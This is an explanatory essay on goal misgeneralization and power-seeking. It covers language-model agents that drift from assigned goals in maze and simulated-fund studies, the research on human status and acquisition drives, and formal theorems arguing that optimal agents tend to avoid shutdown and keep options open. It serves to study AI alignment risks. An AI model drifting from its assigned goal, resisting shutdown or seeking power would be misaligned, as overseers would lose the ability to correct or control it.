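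Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half if it had no preference between the routes. Some attraction to the key remained, though it was much weaker than in the chest game and did little harm to the model's performance.

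A means can also replace an end during a single task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models manage a simulated investment fund with the goal of minimizing carbon emissions. The models first had to maximize profit, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the original goal, and the drift grew with the length of the profit phase. The models failed to sell shares in polluting companies more often than they bought new ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were mainly copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, though the evidence is only suggestive.

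The purpose here came from an instruction rather than training, but the failure is similar. The models kept pursuing profit after it had stopped serving the goal they pursued it for.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps when messages from colleagues and investors pressed them to change goals. But many drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. In the hardest version, the fund had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to profit. The weaker model ran the fund for those 32 steps and the next ten. Of the newer models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the goal correctly and put new money into profitable companies, but did not sell the shares they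 had inherited.

It is unclear which failure this is. The models may have aimed at profit but pursued it badly, which would be loss of competence. Menon and colleagues count it as drift from the goal, because the instructions explicitly told the models to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other tests. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in execution. The models' stated goals can't settle the question either, since they stated the right goal and did not fully act on it.

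A low score alone can't show that an ability has gone. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built an extreme example by training a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy under that label rose to 63%, and accuracy under label B fell to zero, although the questions were identical. The model had learned to play Alice almost every time, so it refused questions under label B that it could still answer under label A.

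### Whether an aim is only a way of speaking

A skeptic may say that none of these systems has an aim. On this view, the coin agent has many responses to patterns on a screen, and "it wants to go right" is only our summary of them. Whether the agent has lost its competence or its purpose would then depend on how we describe it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a position of this kind in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They consider a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or an end to its hunger. They argue that no measurement can objectively establish what the mouse is after, because we can always describe its goal in finer detail. A measurement can only show how well some model of a goal-seeking agent fits the mouse. They also point out that if the maze has no cheese, a mouse looking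 for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random.

Neither failure requires the system to have an aim in any rich sense. Shah and colleagues require only that its behavior in the new setting amount to performing some other task well, and that it still be able to do the intended one. They explicitly do not require it to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. Whether a system meets these conditions is partly a matter of fact, because ascribing an aim to it leads to predictions that can turn out wrong. For example, "it aims to move right" would have been a bad description of the coin agent if the agent had stopped at the permeable wall.

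Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They worked out how probable a given path through a grid would be if an agent were heading for some square, averaged over all the squares it might be heading for. They compared this with the path's probability if a simple device were reacting in fixed ways to whatever lay directly ahead. They tested the method on paths they had constructed themselves. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random, as a system might after losing its competence. The method needs a list of possible goals in advance and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

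Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested aims on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using all 276 pairs that can be formed from 24 objects. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B would be

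1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair, and were right 89.7% of the time. Agents that had trained on two objects also kept some attraction to the color and shape of the first.

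These predictions would have failed if the agents had responded to each new pair in some unrelated way. But agents that only respond to cues could also behave as predicted, by adding their attraction to a color to their attraction to a shape. The result shows that describing these agents by their aims is useful, even though they may contain nothing more than such a sum.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was placed elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time,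 while predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time. The agent tended to go to the cheese when it was close by.

They also found that 11 of the 128 groups of numbers at one stage of the agent's neural network track where the cheese is. They replaced these numbers with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a new part of the maze, though they could not send it wherever they wanted.

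This agent's behavior doesn't fit a single aim. When it goes to the corner instead of to distant cheese, it has lost its purpose if we take the corner as its aim, but its competence if we take the cheese as its aim. The experiments support the more precise description that both places attract the agent and distance helps determine where it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard could still ask whether it seeks the cheese itself or only a yellow patch on the screen. Answering that would require mazes that contain one without the other.

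## Human status and acquisition drives in modern settings

The desire for social status seems to work better in modern life than the taste for sugar does. People still recognize status and pursue it, whether their society grants it for money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success. Some plan for decades to become prominent in professions that didn't exist among our foraging ancestors. In the blog post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre uses this to challenge a common account of human evolution, in which natural selection gave people a desire for sex as a stand-in for reproduction, and the stand-in stopped working once people had contraception.

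Tyre compares this with male sexual preferences. Heterosexual men tend to like visible features that used to go with fertility, such as unwrinkled skin, and a man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. Tyre can't list similar features for status because its signs vary so much between cultures and keep changing. People even work for a good reputation on internet forums, among strangers they never see.

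After much criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. Tyre accepts that evolution failed to make people want inclusive fitness, but questions the explanation some people give, that evolution can only make animals want things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Status seems to be a counterexample, because people have to learn what counts as status where they live and then use their full intelligence to get it. Tyre guesses that wanting status helped our ancestors reproduce more than wanting fitness itself would have, or that the desire for status was easier to build into a brain.

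Tyre worries in a footnote that we may be giving the name "status" to whatever people in every culture turned out to pursue, and then treating their pursuit of it as a discovery. A commenter on the post adds that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but that learning this created no wish to be groomed. Answering the worry requires defining status independently of what people want, and then checking whether they want it.

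### Status as a basic motive

Psychologists have tried roughly that. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. They call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria:

- Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health.
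- It leads to many kinds of goal-directed behavior.
- It does not derive from some other motive.
- It appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

In studies of friends, coworkers and neighbors, a person one standard deviation higher in status was, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's long-term moods better than satisfying any other need did. A study that followed business students into their first jobs makes it less likely that status and well-being are linked only because cheerful people earn more respect. Students became happier if they had more status among their new coworkers than among their old classmates, and less happy if they had less.

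In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title, though they did not have to act on their answers. Hormone levels are harder to fake than survey answers. An analysis of 208 laboratory studies found that the stress hormone cortisol rose most when other people could judge a participant's performance, for example during mental arithmetic in front of an audience. The rise was more than three times as large as when participants took a hard test in private or heard sudden loud noises.

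Anderson and colleagues offer less evidence on the last two criteria. They admit that cross-cultural research is scant, and they test only one other motive from which the desire for status might derive, the need to belong. That explanation seems wrong, because status still predicted well-being when researchers controlled for how well a group accepted someone. But people might want status because it gets them influence and scarce goods. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that present-day social conditions could produce a widespread desire for status even if evolution had not. Tyssedal, in *Concern with position and cooperation*, cites some evidence against a purely practical motive. In an experiment by Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler (2004), people gave up money for status that brought them nothing else.

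People also seem to want more status than others have. In an experiment reported in *Striving for superiority*, 226 participants were happier as the only high-ranking person than as one equal among many. In a national survey reported in the same paper, 715 people preferred to rank above others even if this left everyone, themselves included, with less absolute status.

The status that Anderson and colleagues describe is also called prestige. Many researchers distinguish it from dominance, which is rank that a person wins or keeps through fear. People obey an armed police officer because of dominance and line up to meet a rock star because of prestige. Zeng et al. report in *Dominance in humans* that researchers disagree about how much dominance matters in human groups, and that some argue it does little to determine rank.

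Prestige probably spreads to new settings more easily than dominance, since a singer can have a million admirers without meeting any of them, while a bully needs some way to hurt each victim. Modern institutions provide new ways to do this, as when a manager fires people or a forum's moderator bans them. The review by Anderson and colleagues leaves out studies of dominance, so its evidence for a basic motive covers only prestige.

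### Money and possessions

Our foraging ancestors had no money, so selection can't have given people a desire for money as such. People may want it because it buys things they already want, because it brings status, or because an older drive to acquire and keep things has become attached to it.

The evidence for the link with status is fairly good. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. People compete most over things that others can see or admire. Anderson and colleagues report that people cared about outdoing others in attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least about having more vacation. A later study found that people were more competitive about income and house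 size than about health and safety.

People also have to learn which possessions impress others. Among the Tsimane', who hunt, forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on showy goods such as watches and radios. In a university research group that a sociologist studied in the 1950s, income did not affect status, which depended mainly on technical skill.

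Less evidence supports a separate drive to own things. In many experiments, people show an endowment effect, demanding more for an object they have just received than they would have paid for it. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Coren Apicella, Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this effect among the Hadza. The researchers gave each person one of two similar items at random and offered to swap it for the other. Hadza in remote camps swapped about half the time, as expected if ownership made no difference to them. Those who lived near tourists and markets swapped only about a quarter of the time. A fixed instinct to keep possessions should have appeared in both groups. Perhaps trading teaches people to hold on to what they have, though the Hadza also share much of what they get, which could weaken attachment to possessions in remote camps.

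### Status and the number of children

High status used to help people reproduce. *Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020) lists food, territory, mates, allies and care during illness among the benefits of high status. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 wills that English men left between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The wealthiest of these men had nearly twice as many surviving children as the poorest.

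Industrialization generally reversed this pattern, and richer and more successful people in modern urban societies had fewer children than others. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining called this reversal the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The only exceptions he found were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were unusually high, and sociobiologists tended to cite them.

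Daniel Pérusse proposed a partial answer in 1993, and Kanazawa repeated the analysis with a large American sample in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* Wealthy men did not have more children than poor men, but they had more sexual partners and more sex. Kanazawa argues that they would also have had more children without contraception. If so, this would be a loss of purpose, since men gained status as skillfully as ever and it still brought them more sex, but contraception kept that from leading to more descendants.

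Finnish records suggest that the number of partners people have lived with is a poor guide to how many children they have today. In *A matter of time*, Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues (2023) followed 219,086 people born between 1969 and 1972 until the age of 46. People who had lived with more partners had more children on average, but only because about 8% had never lived with a partner and rarely had children. Among everyone else, those with more partners had fewer children, except for men in the lowest quarter of incomes. People who had spent more years with a partner tended to have more children. These findings suggest that status now affects reproduction mainly through whether people find a partner and stay together, though they don't refute Kanazawa's claim about a world without contraception.

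More recent data also cast doubt on the idea that status has stopped leading to more children. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2023) adds up the income Swedes earned between the ages of 20 and 60. *Childlessness drives the sex difference* compares incomes and family size in 13 European countries, and *Salaries, degrees, and babies* uses national surveys from Japan. The sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft summarizes similar research on the United States in the Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich*. The table shows how income was related to having children.

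| Population | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 13 European countries | No relation, or slightly more children with higher income | Fewer children with higher income |
| Sweden, born 1940–70 | More children with higher income | Fewer at first, but more among those born later |
| United States | More children with higher income | Fewer children with higher income |
| Japan, born 1971–75 | More likely to have children with each step up in income | Least likely to have children if in regular employment |

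The Swedish income figures for women include child support and parental benefits, so having children directly raises the income that Kolk measured. Hopcroft points out that when only earnings from work are counted, Swedish women who earn more still have fewer children. For men, counting only earnings weakens the relation between income and number of children, but it remains positive.

Much of the difference among men comes from those who never marry or have children. In Tokyo in 2003, 85% of men aged 25 to 34 in the lowest income group were unmarried, compared with 35% in the highest. The gap may widen. Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues (2025) report in *Growing divergences* that first births in the Nordic countries have recently fallen fastest among less educated men and women.

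This evidence doesn't prove that status causes people to have children. Reliable and healthy men may be more likely both to earn well and to marry, and fathers may work more because they have families to support. Income is also only a rough measure of esteem as Anderson and colleagues meant it.

A further problem is that these studies compare people who have status with people who lack it, while evolution gave us a desire for status. Suppose 100 people strive hard for status. Twenty succeed and have 2.2 children on average, and the other 80 have 1.6. Of another 100 people who don't strive, five gain status anyway and also average 2.2 children, while the other 95 average 1.8. People with status then have more children than people without it (2.2 compared with about 1.7). But the strivers average 1.72 children and the others 1.82, so in this example wanting status reduces the number of children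 people have, even though those with status have more. This seems at least possible in fields such as professional music, where many people strive and few succeed.

It is therefore uncertain whether the desire for status still serves its original purpose. Within about two centuries, the relation between income and number of children has changed direction at least once for men, and twice in some countries. Genes can't have changed much in that time, and people seem to have pursued status throughout. Contraception, marriage customs and the difficulty of combining a career with small children are more likely causes.

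### What is innate and what people learn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people evolved simpler drives than a desire for status. In *Social status part 2/2*, he proposed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, and that learning accounts for the rest. His later essay *Social drives 2* treats the drive to feel liked or admired as one effect of a broader mechanism, "Approval Reward." Through this mechanism, we feel pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems to have good feelings about us, and displeasure when those feelings seem bad. Byrnes still considers the drive to feel feared separate, and thinks it is the main source of dominance-seeking.

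On this account, people learn from experience what wins approval where they live. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy the clothes of seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore those of forty-year-olds. They don't need a general idea of status to do this. A boy might want a solo in the school choir and, thirty years later, a seat on the town council, without noticing that the two wishes have anything in common. This fits the observation that people in every culture care about status, though its signs vary. It also makes Tyre's claim less surprising, because evolution would not have had to build an abstract concept of status into the brain.

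A rival explanation is that people learn to want status because it is useful. Someone others defer to can more often choose the restaurant, get help with a sick child or win an argument about money. Anyone with ordinary desires would discover this sooner or later. Status would then be an instrumentally convergent goal, as money is for the chess robot. Byrnes accepts this as only part of the explanation.

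An example that Byrnes uses for fear helps separate the two explanations. People avoid cliffs both because they have an inborn fear of heights and because they know that falling would hurt. They avoid playing with loaded guns because of what they have learned, and they avoid large harmless spiders because of an inborn reaction. The best evidence for an innate desire for approval would therefore be a case like the spiders, where a person wants approval despite knowing that it brings no benefit.

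People can want prestige even among strangers they will never meet. Suppose a woman answers chemistry questions on a forum under a false name. She has told nobody about the account and can't mention it to an employer, and the other users will never feed, hire or defend her. Many people in her position still check their votes several times a day. Wanting approval only for its practical benefits would not explain this, and neither would a fixed response to smiles and tones of voice, since votes involve neither.

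Approval Reward can explain this. According to Byrnes, the reaction begins with people we meet in person, but the brain extends it to situations with a similar meaning, including online ones. Even imagining that someone approves of us gives a little pleasure. Byrnes noticed an urge to reread a blog post whenever somebody important had praised it, apparently to picture that person reading and liking each paragraph.

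A defender of the learned explanation can reply that the woman wants approval out of habit. Approval was useful to her so often in childhood that she came to want it automatically, and the forum triggers that desire, as the roundabout triggered the commuter's left turn. Both explanations predict the same behavior at first, but they differ about what should happen later. A habit that formed only because approval was useful should weaken after years of useless approval, while an innate reward would keep strengthening it. To test this, researchers would have to follow anonymous contributors for a long time and exclude those who write mainly because they enjoy chemistry.

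Differences between people give some support to Byrnes. Status is useful to nearly everyone, but people who grow up in the same culture differ greatly in how much they care about it, as we would expect if an innate drive were stronger in some of them. In Byrnes's account, people with sociopathy feel little or no Approval Reward and readily play for pity when it gets them what they want, whereas most people find being pitied unpleasant. If calculation alone produced ordinary concern for approval, people with sociopathy, who can also calculate, should behave more like everyone else. The evidence is still thin, because Byrnes infers the brain mechanism mostly from behavior and says that nobody has yet identified some of the groups of neurons it requires.

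Both explanations give the same account of how status-seeking carries over to a new setting. The forum user relies on a drive that makes certain outcomes feel good, a general ability to learn what leads to them, and an ability to plan. She has no stored routine for collecting votes like the one a herring gull chick has for pecking at a red spot. Only the drive has to be old, because she can learn within her lifetime that citations now bring status as hunting skill once did. A mayfly can't make a similar adjustment when it meets a solar panel. The narrowness objection is therefore much weaker against an agent that combines drives with general learning than against one that has only fixed responses.

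### Game scores and follower counts

People can learn new sources of approval, so the drive can also settle on poor ones. Byrnes gives a partly invented example of an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him defeat the last enemy in a video game. The adult watches, repeats that he doesn't care, and walks away. The boy loves the game, so he assumes that anyone who watches must be impressed, and he is delighted by the admiration he imagines.

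A game player whom thousands of others admire has real status among them, since status always depends on the group. Some readers of Tyre's post dismissed status in games, hobbies and forums as fake, but another commenter answered that people want the esteem of other people, whether or not it impresses outsiders. A widely admired player has achieved the aim of the status drive, though the admiration may bring none of the food, allies or care that once came with it. Someone who raises a score that nobody else will ever see may just like the game rather than be seeking status. If we counted every hobby as status-seeking, the idea would predict very little because it would fit any behavior.

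Follower counts are a clearer trap, because they can rise without any new admirers. Suppose a man has 10,000 followers and learns that 9,000 of them are automated accounts. We can apply Tyre's test about infertility and ask whether knowing the truth removes the attraction. Diet cola tastes sweet even to someone who knows it contains no sugar, but the man's pleasure in his followers would probably fade, because he wanted people to think well of him. Once a person knows the facts, a false signal of status therefore loses more of its appeal than a false signal of sugar.

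Knowledge doesn't always help, however. Byrnes compares the reaction to approval with the anxiety of someone sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider, who is anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. Similarly, the man may still feel a small thrill whenever his follower count rises. He may also keep the false followers because they impress visitors to his page, in which case the deception brings him some real status.

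Even sincere approval can come without honest advice or practical help. Powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes attributes this to their choosing agreeable company because it feels good, and to the strong pull that even frank people feel to please someone important. The powerful person then gets plenty of approval but very little honest advice. In a reply to Tyre, Byrnes suggests that people could become addicted to flattering digital friends for similar reasons. Such software could supply as much approval as its user wanted, but not the help during an illness or a quarrel that used to come from people who thought well of us.

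## Why rules that preserve resources and options may work in most environments

A drive for status can carry over to new settings because people learn what brings status there. A rule for gathering resources or keeping options open might instead carry over because it already suits almost every setting. Someone with savings, good health and few commitments will probably be better able to get whatever they turn out to want next year.

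In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would immediately say yes, even if they had no bottle to open, and without comparing how their lives might go with and without one. They seem to value being prepared. The success of a rule that favours being prepared would still depend on the structure of its environment, but most environments might share that structure.

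### Why more options are usually better

Suppose that each of several outcomes has a value between 0 and 1, that every value in this range is equally likely, and that the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the others. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can take the best of three gets 0.75. The best of n outcomes is worth less than x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The average value of the best outcome is therefore

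∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

This holds whatever the agent wants, but each further option adds less. The third adds about 0.083 and the tenth only 0.009. If keeping each option takes away 0.02, the agent should keep six.

The example also assumes that the agent can tell which outcome is best when the time comes. If it picks at random, it gets 0.5 on average, however many outcomes it can reach. The outcomes' values must vary independently too. Three buses to the same town are hardly better than one, because anyone who doesn't want to go there has no use for any of them.

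### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% of its full amount.

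The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best possible behavior would earn from state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as its average optimal value across many reward functions, with two adjustments:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current state, leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

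If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two rewards. If the agent can visit the other state but has to come straight back, the power is about 0.58 when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

These figures depend on which reward functions we average over, and someone could choose a set that gives the dead end the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider every way of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything it could do on the left, plus something extra. The agent can reach the left side only by going left now, and the right side only by going right now. Whenever a reward function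 makes going left better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes going right better. Going right is therefore optimal under at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as going left.

They prove a similar result about shutdown for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever. If it could have settled in several other states instead, most ways of shuffling the rewards among states make it better to avoid shutdown.

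More power does not always make an action better. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, someone who wants to visit the next village should take the lane that goes there, even if the motorway gives access to fifty towns.

The theorems also don't show that agents will accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, for agents that give great weight to the distant future. The case for gathering resources therefore also depends on assuming that resources provide options.

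These results don't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because they average over goals within a single environment, while the theorems average over environments. But an agent that doesn't know its environment has no guarantee that an action that seems to keep more options open actually does.

### Agents that do not optimize

Real agents rarely find the best possible behavior. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents can tend to preserve their options without finding it. In one example, Pac-Man can go left and be eaten by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being eaten is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so an agent that picks the most valuable outcome survives in four of the six cases.

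An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three. So does one that picks the least valuable outcome, if we again count all six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable. Any settings that lead a retargetable agent to the ghost can be changed to lead it to a fruit instead, and more settings lead to a fruit than to the ghost. An agent that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

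This limits how far the theorem applies to compiled strategies, because a fixed habit resembles the agent that always goes left. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which would have produced different behavior if the designers had rewarded something else. Their result therefore describes which habits training tends to produce and doesn't predict what an existing habit will do in a new environment.

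How well the training process explores also matters. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about the final screen require leaving. But DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to learn how to leave, so no choice of rewards can get it out of the room. A method that can explore three more rooms might learn to fetch a sword from one of them if the reward for the sword is higher than the reward for the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so tend to produce agents that seek power.

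An agent's ignorance can change which position gives it more power. Turner and colleagues describe a fork with two outcomes on the left and three on the right, where two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The right side offers more power in principle, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions. In practice, it can choose between two outcomes on the left and has only one on the right.

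### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the theory to agents that leave their training environment. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. In the coin game, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible. They assume that the agent has learned one such goal, picked at random, and that it faces a situation from which it can't return to any state it met in training.

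Training did not constrain how much the agent values the new states, so shuffling those values always gives another goal compatible with training. Suppose the agent can shut down, and its goal favors doing so. Shutdown brings a reward only once, but the agent can visit some of the other states repeatedly. If it gives enough weight to the future, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of these states produces a goal that favors staying on. With n such states, every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor staying on, or at least 90% when n is nine.

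Turner later argued that we can infer little about real systems from this result, because training does not pick a goal at random from all the goals compatible with it. One of Turner's examples was the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, which tended to go to both cheese and the top-right corner. Few compatible goals would lead to this behavior, since most of them give arbitrary values to unfamiliar positions. Turner had predicted this behavior by assuming that the agent would pursue whatever had regularly accompanied reward.

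Krakovna replied that the compatible goals are meant to predict only an agent's tendency to seek power, not its behavior in general. She expected a system pursuing the things Turner described to show some of that tendency too. This is plausible, but the figure of n/(n + 1) would no longer apply, because it depends on the goal being chosen at random. Turner has since expressed regret about the time spent on the theorems, but still thinks we can learn something from them about agents that plan with goals of their own. That would exclude agents that only follow compiled strategies.

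### Empowerment

An agent can also try to keep its options open without having any other goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, propose that it could maximize a quantity called empowerment:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Their mutual information, I(A; S), measures in bits how much the sensor reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including at random.

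*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, if chance plays no part, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings it can bring about. With base-2 logarithms, a prisoner who can bring about four distinguishable situations has 2 bits of empowerment. If she can bring about 64 after her release, she has 6 bits. A dead agent has none, so an agent that maximizes empowerment will avoid dying.

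Calculating empowerment means predicting the results of each sequence of actions, so an agent that does this before every move is planning. Counting the available moves takes less computation. Klyubin and colleagues note that this count, known as mobility, is a powerful heuristic in the board game Othello. They suggest that the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status and a person's bank balance measure options in a similar way. More sugar gives the bacterium time to reach promising places, higher status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities.

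Empowerment doesn't measure whether the options matter. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable positions provides 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice between going to a hospital, a job and home provides less than 2. A designer can correct this by choosing which parts of the world the agent's sensors register, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes. But that choice reintroduces an assumption about what the agent should care about.

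### Counting options and valuing them

Thorstad raises a similar problem for the power-seeking theorems. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favor entering it.

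If this correctly predicts what real agents would do, designers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that all of Dreamland is much the same, then counting states does not predict its choices well, and the argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

This objection seems right that the number of options alone is not enough. Three outcomes were better than one in the first example because their values varied independently. The values of Dreamland's states largely rise and fall together, so having more of them adds little. The argument still works for options that differ in ways the agent cares about, as the things that money can buy usually do.

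Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by shuffling its values. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have become a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to the list of options, most ways of shuffling the values would favor a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one.

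That is a strong objection to predicting an agent's goals by counting permutations. It has less force against the claim that keeping options open is a useful rule, because a single agent's needs also vary. A forager may need water one day, shade the next and a way past a flooded river the day after. If she can't predict which she will need, the random values in the example describe her situation fairly well, even though her basic goals never change.

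According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that very intelligent agents may tend to favor choices that leave options open, but doubts that this would lead them to take power from people. Taking power could remove options, since it might leave them fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to leave options open is also weaker than a tendency to maximize the chance that they remain. Gallow adds that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, but we still don't know whether money or territory provides it.

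### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the argument. He models an agent's position as giving it a set of lotteries to choose from, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

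Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table shows the expected value of each kind of influence, calculated from Tarsney's general formulas.

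| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent should choose the veto, and the hard-to-please agent should choose the boost. If we don't know which kind of agent it is, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

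The rule of thumb "keep your options open" has the same problem. It doesn't help anyone choose between insurance, which resembles the veto, and a lottery ticket, which resembles the boost. Tarsney notes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive for almost any goal. But in a world with many powerful agents, seeking power usually brings risks and rules out some desirable options, such as a quiet private life.

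### Where the rules stop working

Holding resources gives an agent useful options only in some environments. The environment needs at least three features:

- The resources keep until the agent has a use for them.
- The agent can exchange them freely for things that differ in value.
- Other agents do not punish hoarding, or reward those who give up resources and options.

Perishable goods lack the first feature. A family that catches 40 kilograms of fish and can eat only 4 before the rest spoils gains nothing from the other 36 unless it can preserve, sell or give them away. Giving them away may be a good choice, since neighbors who eat well today may share their own catch next week. A rule of piling up food fails here, but the principle of holding something back for later still works, because the neighbors' goodwill lasts longer than the fish.

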